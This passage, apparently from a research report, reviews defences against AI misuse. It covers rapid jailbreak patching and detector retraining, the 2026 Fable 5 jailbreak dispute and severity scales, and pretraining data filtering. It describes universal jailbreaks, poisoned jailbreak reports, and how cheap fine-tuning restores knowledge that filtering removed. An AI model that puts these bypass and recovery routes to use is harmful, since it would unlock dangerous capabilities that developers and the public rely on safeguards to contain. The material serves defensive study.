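A patch can prevent harm only if the developer notices the jailbreak, responds quickly, and does both before anyone has used it to do something serious. RapidResponseBench assumes the first two conditions, because each test begins when the developer already has a successful jailbreak. Peng and colleagues discuss all three as limits on their method, and later work gives some idea of how often they are met.

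In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% as new jailbreaks became popular.

They then retrained the detector every week on its own labels, treating them all as correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, and nobody had to label any data after the first month. Retraining worked even though some of the detector's labels were wrong, because jailbreaks changed gradually. The detector recognised most of each week's new prompts and could learn their unfamiliar features.

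The result applies mainly to people who copy existing jailbreaks. About 3,000 of the 3,900 prompts combine 76 jailbreaks from one website with different harmful requests. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector. A completely new technique could defeat the detector, which would then label the successful attacks as harmless and learn from them.

Piet and colleagues also built a monitor to find new techniques by testing what a prompt does. When the chatbot gives an answer that seems harmful, the monitor separates the harmful request from the text around it and tries that text with ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the text is probably a universal jailbreak. The monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. That false positive rate is too high for automatic retraining, but the monitor found some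 new attacks that the self-trained detector had missed. It isn't designed to find a jailbreak that unlocks only one kind of behaviour.

Other harmful prompts are hard to notice because they don't look like attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a guard that retrains itself when it receives a prompt unlike its training data. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this guard on six new threats. It never reacted to two of them, both kinds of misinformation, because the prompts looked like ordinary questions.

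Ming and colleagues describe how the Chinese security company Sangfor automated updates to its commercial filter, a small classifier that screens prompts and answers for customers' chatbots. Once staff confirm a new threat, AI agents write about 4,000 training examples, check them, retrain the classifier and test it. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did everything. From April to June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the other one, which used a language in which the AI agents wrote poor examples. At the old pace of three or four threats a month, staff would have handled six to eight of the 15 in those two months.

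The company's patches could reduce either missed attacks or false positives without increasing the other. About half of the generated examples are harmless. For a new topic, these are harmless requests about that topic, so the classifier can't succeed by blocking the whole topic. The gambling update raised the share of harmful requests caught from 43% to 99% and cut the share of harmless ones wrongly flagged from 18% to 1.5%. For role-play prompts, the classifier already caught 97% of the harmful ones but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. The update reduced that 67% to 1.7% without letting more attacks through. Each update also retrains the classifier on the examples from earlier updates, so that a new patch doesn't undo an old one.

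These results are impressive, but the 16 to 24 hours begin only when staff confirm a threat. By then the threat has already got past the filter in real use, sometimes for an unknown length of time. Sangfor learns of threats from customers, internal testers, research papers and security forums, and from software that looks for clusters of unusual conversations. The company has a person confirm each one, partly to stop attackers from feeding the system misleading examples. Huang and colleagues showed that tampered jailbreak reports can corrupt a classifier that learns from them.

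Even if a developer blocks a jailbreak within a day, someone may find the next one faster. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. Most attackers would need longer, because the institute's testers are among the best in the world, but a developer that patches one technique a day still can't expect to block them all.

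How much a day's delay matters depends on the harm. If a fraudster uses a jailbreak to write 500 emails a day, a patch after one day prevents 14,500 of the 15,000 emails they would have sent in a month. If someone needs a single set of instructions for a weapon, they may get it within an hour, long before the patch. Peng and colleagues conclude that rapid patching alone may be inadequate where one answer can directly cause serious harm. It works better where misuse takes many exchanges, or where people first try out a jailbreak on something trivial, which gives the developer a chance to notice.

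For the most dangerous knowledge, then, the developer needs to hear about a jailbreak from someone who doesn't intend to use it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that let outsiders report security problems. In mid-2026, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding and may publish it after agreeing the timing with the company. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, and the programme doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

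### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic set up that programme after its newest model, Claude Fable 5, was taken offline because of an outside report of a jailbreak. After the model's release on 9 June 2026, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past its safeguards to get help with software vulnerabilities. According to *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026), the Trump administration learned of this partly through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

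On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The order was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict an AI model, according to CNAS.

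David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's version the next day. According to *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), Sacks wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly issued the order after he refused. Sacks argued that the bypass had to be serious because only Fable's safeguards separated the public from the capabilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself had wanted the government to regulate as a cyberweapon. Fortune (2026) also reported that officials believed the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities.

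Anthropic maintained that the bypass was minor. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and that the demonstration Anthropic had seen identified a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that no leading company could release a new model if regulators applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

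Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, she described the report's contents as ordinary defensive work. The researchers had used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. The requests that worked were for help with repairing code and testing the repairs, which Moussouris called "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

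Moussouris denied that this was a bypass. But no one in these accounts disputes that Fable 5 refused one request about the code and complied with another, or suggests that Anthropic had changed the safeguards before the order. They disagree about how useful the model's help would be to an attacker. The government's concern had some basis, because a model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, and as Kahn points out, an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. But finding vulnerabilities that someone has already published or planted is poor evidence that the bypass gave access to Mythos's most unusual abilities, such as carrying out a whole attack by itself.

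The published evidence therefore favours Anthropic's view of how severe the jailbreak was, though most of it comes from the company or from an expert it chose. The order may also have had other causes. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials did not mention this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak.

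### What the 99% figure measures

After reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier for Fable 5. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. The 19 days included negotiations and government testing, so they can't be compared with Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours.

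The 99% figure is similar to the 99.6% from RapidResponseBench because both measure how well a patch blocks the technique it was built to block. Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how well the new classifier blocks variants of that technique (93.6% in RapidResponseBench) or attackers who know about the classifier and try to evade it. The 99% figure therefore doesn't show that Fable 5 now resists 99% of jailbreaks.

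The figure also doesn't measure how much harm the patch prevents. When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found that this model, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, blocking it takes almost nothing away from them. If the government was right, the patch may have closed a dangerous gap, but nobody knows how many similar gaps remain.

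Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish how many more. Moussouris had written in June that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block the behaviour, so she was wrong if fixing means blocking. But in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that the new false positives were the damage she had warned about. She added that most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos, so they have to do some of their defensive work with a weaker model.

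This patch increased false positives, whereas Sangfor's had reduced them. A likely reason is that many jailbreaks wrap a harmful request in peculiar text, like the lantern protocol, and a classifier can learn to recognise that text without blocking anything ordinary users write. Sangfor's harmful gambling requests also differed from the harmless ones in what they asked for. But a programmer who wants to repair a vulnerability and an attacker who wants to find one may send exactly the same code and request, and more training examples can't help a classifier tell identical requests apart.

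### The safety margin

In July 2026 Anthropic published four categories of use that Fable 5's classifiers should or shouldn't block. The classifiers should block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid. For now they should also block "high-risk dual use" work, such as developing exploits or breaking into a system to test its defences. Security professionals do this work every day, but the classifiers can't distinguish authorised work from unauthorised work.

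"Low-risk dual use" covers tasks that help defenders more than attackers, such as finding vulnerabilities that other available models can already find. Anthropic wants to allow many of these requests but blocks a large share of them as part of its safety margin, which is the set of requests it deliberately blocks even though they are probably harmless. The last category is benign use, which the classifiers are supposed to allow.

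Because of the margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier reaches only requests that were probably harmless anyway, and the attacker needs a much better one to reach the dangerous material. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says the jailbreaks reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, fall within it. With a wide margin, more of the successful jailbreaks will be harmless, which affects how any count of them should be interpreted.

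Anthropic lists debugging code and fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign uses. The June patch therefore increased false positives in work that the company says it does not want to block.

### Grading a jailbreak's severity

In June the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun developing a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An early draft runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

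The draft scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise, for instance if no fix is likely soon. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other three criteria.

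Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but one that produces the same output today scores zero because every security scanner already detects the vulnerability. Jailbreaks therefore become less severe on this scale whenever another company releases a capable model with weak safeguards.

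CNAS had proposed its own four criteria a few days before Fable 5 returned. The two schemes overlap but aren't identical.

| What the scheme grades | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak unlocks | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests it works for | Breadth of capability gain | Universality |
| Effort needed to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate criterion |
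| How easily other people can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Whether it works for one exchange, a long conversation or extended independent work | No separate criterion | Depth |

Neither scheme would have settled the June dispute by itself. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass gave attackers little or nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, which would put it at or near CJS-0. Officials believed it unlocked dangerous capabilities, which would give it a much higher score. The two sides would still have had to agree on who should measure how much the bypass helped attackers. CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from several companies, and match the government's response to the result. A model might then be patched after a minor jailbreak and withdrawn only after a severe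 one.

### Retuning the biology filter

A developer that blocks more after each reported jailbreak will gradually turn away more legitimate users, unless it also loosens the filter where it is too strict. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people could use the model for other things while the company worked on a more precise classifier. In July 2026, Moussouris mocked the result, writing that even a question about flatulence in bees could set off the bioweapons filter. Anthropic loosened the biology filter in August.

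According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, then retrained the classifier to match. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier reduced the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85%.

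Most of the improvement should be in everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and in some clinical work. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so Anthropic doesn't consider it usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Like Anthropic's other refusal figures, the 85% covers both justified and mistaken blocks. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research questions. It did not publish attack success rates before and after the change, which would show whether the looser filter is also easier to jailbreak.

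## Does removing dangerous knowledge from the training data make a model unable to help?

Filters and patches have to keep catching attempts to extract dangerous knowledge because the model still has it. If a model never learned how to make a poisonous gas, a jailbreak that defeated every other safeguard still could not extract the instructions. Developers can try to create such a model by deleting the relevant documents before pretraining. But any search will miss some documents, a model can infer some facts from others, and a user can supply text that the developer removed.

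The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance*, from August 2025. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered versions of it. They tried to remove published research on subjects such as dual-use virology, which is fairly harmless itself but can stand in for more dangerous biology. They did not work with real weapons instructions.

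### Searching 410 million documents

The researchers first built a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on the unwanted subjects, and the researchers kept those that were more common there than in other biology papers. A text search then let through every document that contained fewer than two of the blocklisted terms, which was 91.58% of the 410 million documents in the main collection.

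In tests, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless, because its terms included "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics". The researchers therefore trained a classifier to review the flagged documents. Nearly all their examples of unwanted text were scientific papers, but the same facts might appear online in a lecture or an exam. So they had a language model rewrite papers in those forms and added the results to the training examples.

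The classifier scores each part of a document from 0 to 1, and the researchers removed the document if any part scored above 0.0105. They chose a low threshold because they preferred losing harmless documents to missing harmful ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94% of the main collection. Building the classifier and running it on all the flagged text used 0.83% of the computing needed to train one model, and about half of that was used to write practice documents.

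Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, of which the last 50 billion included extra scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions. The "strong filter" removed every document flagged by the blocklist, which was 8.42% of the main collection and 9.36% of the final one. The "weak filter" did the same to the main collection but kept flagged documents in the final one if the classifier cleared them, so it removed only 4.96% of that collection. Because all the models trained on the same number of tokens, any difference in knowledge comes from the content of the training data rather than the amount.

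### A test that rewarded long answers

O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about research related to biological threats. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. But always choosing the longest option scores 46%, so a model could score well above 25% without knowing any biology.

To fix the test, the researchers gave three other models the answer options without the questions. All three picked the right option for 405 questions, which the researchers dropped, leaving 868. The unfiltered model scored 73% on the dropped questions and 43% on the rest, so the original test had overstated its knowledge.

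The researchers also used a format called cloze, in which the model receives a question without the options. They calculated how probable each of the four answers was as a continuation, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. Because the model is never shown the options together, it can't use clues such as one option being longer than the rest. This format suited 1,076 of the questions.

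| Model | Repaired multiple choice | Cloze | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The claim that filtering reduced the models' knowledge to chance holds only for the cloze format, where the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. In multiple choice, they still scored 9 or 10 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. They may have known enough to recognise some right answers without being able to produce them, or some shortcuts may have remained after the repair.

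Lack of practice with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores. When the researchers trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on about 99,000 documents containing such questions, both improved by about 2 points and the gap remained.

Filtering had little effect on the models' general ability. The strong filter lowered the average on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading by half a point, and the weak filter raised it slightly. However, the models' abilities were modest even for their size. Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger model from Meta, scored 65% on the repaired multiple-choice questions, so a developer filtering its training data would have more knowledge to remove.

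### Filtering compared with circuit breaking

The main alternative tested in these experiments was circuit breaking, a form of post-training designed to disrupt a model's processing of dangerous text. It trains a small set of added parameters to leave the network's activations unchanged for harmless text and make them orthogonal to their original values for dangerous text. Two lists of numbers are orthogonal if multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. For example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) are orthogonal because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. This change makes it hard for later parts of the network to use the information they normally receive about the dangerous subject.

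Without tampering, circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering on cloze questions. They differed more in the tests of tamper resistance.

The researchers trained each model on the kind of text that the filter had removed, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. A step is one adjustment of the parameters after a batch of text. Earlier safeguards added in post-training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models regained the missing knowledge much more slowly, and O'Brien and colleagues describe them as more than ten times as resistant to this kind of training as the post-training methods they tested.

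Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. A likely reason is that circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the model and only disrupts access to it. Organisations routinely train open-weight models on their own documents, so they could remove a safeguard of this kind by accident.

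O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific knowledge because precise facts come from a small set of documents, which isn't true of a tendency such as toxicity.

### When the user supplies the missing text

Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning certain facts, but the model can still use those facts if they are in its prompt. To test this, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 difficult biology questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. They asked the questions with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary.

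Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts how the model processes dangerous text, wherever the text comes from. Models with circuit breaking often failed to give the right answer even when the prompt contained it. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore cover different weaknesses, and models with both resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either one alone. But when the researchers combined further training with dangerous text in the prompt, every defence failed.

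The researchers argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, the user could also find and read it, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a user who only needs to locate a fact, but less so for someone who has found a technical paper and can't follow it, since explaining difficult text is one of the things language models do best.

A company that runs its own model can benefit from this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use research only for trusted users. An open-weight developer can't restrict access this way, because anyone who has the model can give it any text.

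### Anthropic's 33% reduction

In its blog post on *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI pointed out that some companies said they filtered training data for safety, but none had published their methods, how much data they removed or how much difference it made. Later in August 2025, Anthropic published some of these details for an experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained models from scratch on what remained. They report that this reduced harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random baseline.

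The raw scores make the result look much smaller. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the wider benchmark that includes WMDP-Bio, the model's accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. Random guessing scores 25%, so Chen and colleagues subtracted 25 from both figures before comparing them:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Out of 1,000 questions, the unfiltered model would get 337 right, the filtered model 308, and a guesser 250. The filtered model therefore kept about 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing.

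Subtracting the guesses is reasonable, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the answers right. The 33% applies only to the score above that level, but it is easy to misread as a fall of one third in the whole score, which would put the filtered model at about 22%, worse than guessing. Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points. If these margins are independent standard errors, the 33% is uncertain by about 5 or 6 percentage points in either direction.

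The same formula gives reductions of 42% for the strong filter and 50% for the weak one on the repaired multiple-choice questions in *Deep Ignorance*. Those filters lowered accuracy by 8 or 9 percentage points. Anthropic's experiment used different questions, filters and models, so the comparison is rough. Anthropic's drop was smaller partly because its unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance.

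Anthropic's experiment also showed that it is hard to choose a good filter without training a model on the filtered data. Chen and colleagues tried six ways of recognising harmful documents, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to apply written rules. They compared most of them on artificial documents using F1, a score that is 1 for a perfect classifier and lower for one that misses harmful documents or flags harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 0.96, followed by a much smaller model trained on labelled examples at 0.94.

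Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so Chen and colleagues used the smaller model. They also tried a two-step filter that added Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the smaller model. The resulting model scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained with no filter, even though the added step should have made the filter more accurate. They suggest this happened because real training documents differ from the artificial ones they had used to compare the classifiers.

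When the researchers filtered the training data with only the smaller classifier, the model was not significantly worse at general knowledge, harmless chemistry and biology, code, mathematics or prose. When they made the filter stricter, performance on harmless chemistry and biology declined first. They did not test how much of the lost knowledge the model would regain with further training.

### Removing words instead of documents

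A document filter keeps or deletes whole texts. Suppose an article about growing vegetables in water has 1,000 tokens, and 20 of them describe the symptoms of food poisoning. A developer who wants to remove medical knowledge must either leave those 20 tokens in or lose the other 980 as well. Models sometimes learn from such small fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

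Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, which is too small to test truly dangerous abilities.

Rathi and Radford first labelled tokens as medical or not using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Claude models wrote a description of each feature and picked out the medical ones. After the researchers discarded those with unreliable descriptions, about 600 remained. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated at least one, even weakly, and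 was next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule can extend the label to the whole phrase "insert the catheter", even though "insert" and "the" are not medical words.

This procedure was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the researchers used it on a sample and trained a small classifier to imitate it. The classifier consists of two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. It needs both because a word such as "virus" may mean a disease or a computer program, and the words that show which may come later in the sentence.

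Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of filtering the labelled tokens. Pretraining normally adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's total error in predicting tokens, called the loss. With loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the text but their errors don't count:

L = −Σ<sub>t</sub> m<sub>t</sub> log p(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token x<sub>t</sub>, and m<sub>t</sub> is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. If the model gives "catheter" a probability of 1%, the error is normally −log 0.01, or about 4.6, and training would make the word more likely next time. With m<sub>t</sub> set to 0, the error is 0 and the model doesn't learn to produce the word. But it can still use the word as context for later ones, so it may learn something about medicine. The second method, removal, prevents this by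 also replacing each medical token with a placeholder, but this leaves gaps in the text.

For the same loss of medical ability, both methods reduced the models' biology ability less than document filtering did. The researchers confirmed this by training 521-million-parameter models at a range of thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens.

Models with 1.8 billion parameters that were trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but showed no noticeable loss in science outside biology or in the humanities. Their answers to open questions were often nonsense, such as one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

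### Refusing to discuss an unknown subject

A model with no medical knowledge might not recognise medical questions well enough to refuse them. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

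The researchers think the token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text, which is fairly easy. But the filtered models were worse at telling one removed subject from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out both would find it hard to teach the model different rules for each.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the dangerous text in the training data and putting a special marker before each hazardous sentence, so that the model can learn the science but treat the marked text differently. This avoids losing useful knowledge that overlaps with dangerous knowledge. But Chen and colleagues object to this general approach because the model still learns the harmful knowledge, and a jailbreak might extract it.

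### Does the effect last as models grow?

Filtering removed more medical ability from Rathi and Radford's larger models than from their smaller ones. The researchers measured this by how much computing it would take to train an unfiltered model to predict medical text as well as the filtered one did. For the largest model trained with token removal, it would take about 1/7,000 of the computing used to train the filtered model. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These figures measure how little medicine the models learned, not how much computing it would take to teach it to them afterwards.

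Two later studies found the same trend. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 5 billion parameters. For the filtered models, they removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp from the training data but kept virology. The larger the models were, the further the filtered ones fell behind the unfiltered ones on the removed subjects, while the gap on other subjects stayed small. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, so the exact figures for those sizes are uncertain.

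The researchers suggest this happens because small models improve mainly by learning how language works in general, which they can learn from any text. Larger models have already learned most of this, so more of their improvement comes from facts about particular subjects, and a filtered model can't get those facts from other documents.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found a similar pattern in models that learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Biologists use these models to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers removed all viral proteins from the training data and compared filtered and unfiltered models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As the models got larger, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones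 at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

The leading commercial models are far larger than any of these, and Roland and colleagues say they haven't verified that the trend continues at that scale. Rathi and Radford worry that it could reverse, because very capable models need fewer examples to learn something and might acquire a dangerous ability from the few documents that a filter missed. If a filter caught 98% of a million documents on a subject, 20,000 would remain. A much more capable model might learn almost everything about the subject from those, even if a small model learned very little.

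A capable model may also need less text on a subject because it can learn from related text. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained without documents about the programming language Rust. Its accuracy on terms in Rust documents was still 52%, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. Rust's similarity to other programming languages probably helped. Dangerous biology also overlaps with ordinary biology, so a developer can't assume that a filtered model knows nothing about the dangerous part.

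Rathi and Radford argue that filtering training data would still help even if large models can work out dangerous facts for themselves. A model that has to reason its way to an answer writes out many intermediate steps, which give a classifier more text for detecting what the user is asking for. This benefit requires that the developer runs the model and can read its reasoning.

### When the filter misses documents

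When Rathi and Radford changed some of their labels at random, a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, even in small models. They could compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text, since even a poor classifier removes more medical text than other text. This worked better in larger models, which can learn the useful subjects from the remaining text, but the strictest filters reduced performance on everything.

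Roland and colleagues tested a more extreme case in which half the training data had no labels and the filter treated all the unlabelled text as safe. The model learned the subjects the filter was meant to remove about as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training, so filtering achieved little.

Their own method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), worked better. It adds a small extra module to the network for each sensitive subject. Labelled text on the subject always trains that module and only sometimes trains the rest of the network. The developer can later switch the module off, which removes most of the knowledge. Once a module has begun to specialise in a subject such as virology, it also seems to absorb much of the unlabelled text on that subject. With half the labels missing, the model with its modules switched off was equivalent to an unfiltered model 60% of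 the way through training.

With GRAM, a developer could also serve different customers from one model, leaving the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and switching it off for the public. Roland and colleagues got five versions from a single training run, whereas filtering the data would have taken five runs. But the method makes training more complicated, and nobody yet knows how well the separation survives post-training.

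### Putting the knowledge back

The 10,000 steps of further training in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* are impressive compared with earlier safeguards, but they aren't expensive. Maiwald and colleagues interpret the results as showing that up to 10,000 steps restore the lost performance, and they estimate that a run of that length would take about 10 hours on a single advanced chip and cost $50. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands more.

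Collecting the dangerous text may cost much more than the computing needed to train a model on it. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that collecting truly dangerous material would require expertise few people have. If so, filtering protects most when the removed documents are hard to find, and much less when anyone can download them.

Protein models are an example of the second situation, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all the lost performance in their largest model for less than $80. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reports that further training can sometimes recover excluded knowledge quickly, and that the filtered model may already contain useful signals. Neither result shows that the recovered models could help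 someone make a weapon, since the tests measured predictions about proteins.

It is unclear whether recovery becomes harder as models grow. Larger protein models needed more further training to recover, both in total and as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell with size in their language models, and that it fell much faster with unlearning than with filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model protected by unlearning needed one-thirteenth as much further training to recover as the model filtered by token removal.

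Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep models ignorant for longer. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false information. They had Claude write two false versions of the biology papers, one with plausible errors and another with obvious nonsense about the parts of cells, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. On multiple-choice questions, the models seemed to relearn the real facts slightly more slowly, but on other tests the false documents often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better, and that thousands of unrelated errors did not give them a coherent false belief.

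A more direct approach has worked better. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They adjusted the parameters this way once after every 50 ordinary training steps. They then tested how much medical text it took to retrain the model to predict as well as one trained on unfiltered data.

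A 1-billion-parameter model protected only by document filtering needed about 100,000 tokens of text, roughly the length of a novel. Token filtering raised this to 230,000, and document filtering with the reverse steps raised it to 2.09 million. The reverse steps helped more in larger models. Adding them to document filtering increased the amount of text needed 3 times at 113 million parameters and 20 times at 1 billion. The reverse steps had little effect on the model's general ability but made it somewhat worse at biology.

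All these amounts are tiny compared with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped once a model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, and a small model may achieve much of that by learning the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether larger models could answer specialised questions. Glarou and Jaggi also gave their models medical questions. The model trained with reverse steps scored lower than the one with document filtering alone throughout the further training, but by the end it did no worse than the model with token filtering.

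## Does removing toxic text from the training data make a model better behaved?

Developers were removing obscene and insulting text from training data years before anyone tried to remove text about dangerous biology. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists many models trained on data filtered this way, including Google's T5 from 2019, whose developers dropped every web page that contained a word from a public list of obscene terms. Such filters make a model write less toxic text but also weaken it in other ways. Two experiments in 2025 suggested that some exposure to harmful text can make a model easier to train to behave well.

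### The first toxicity filters

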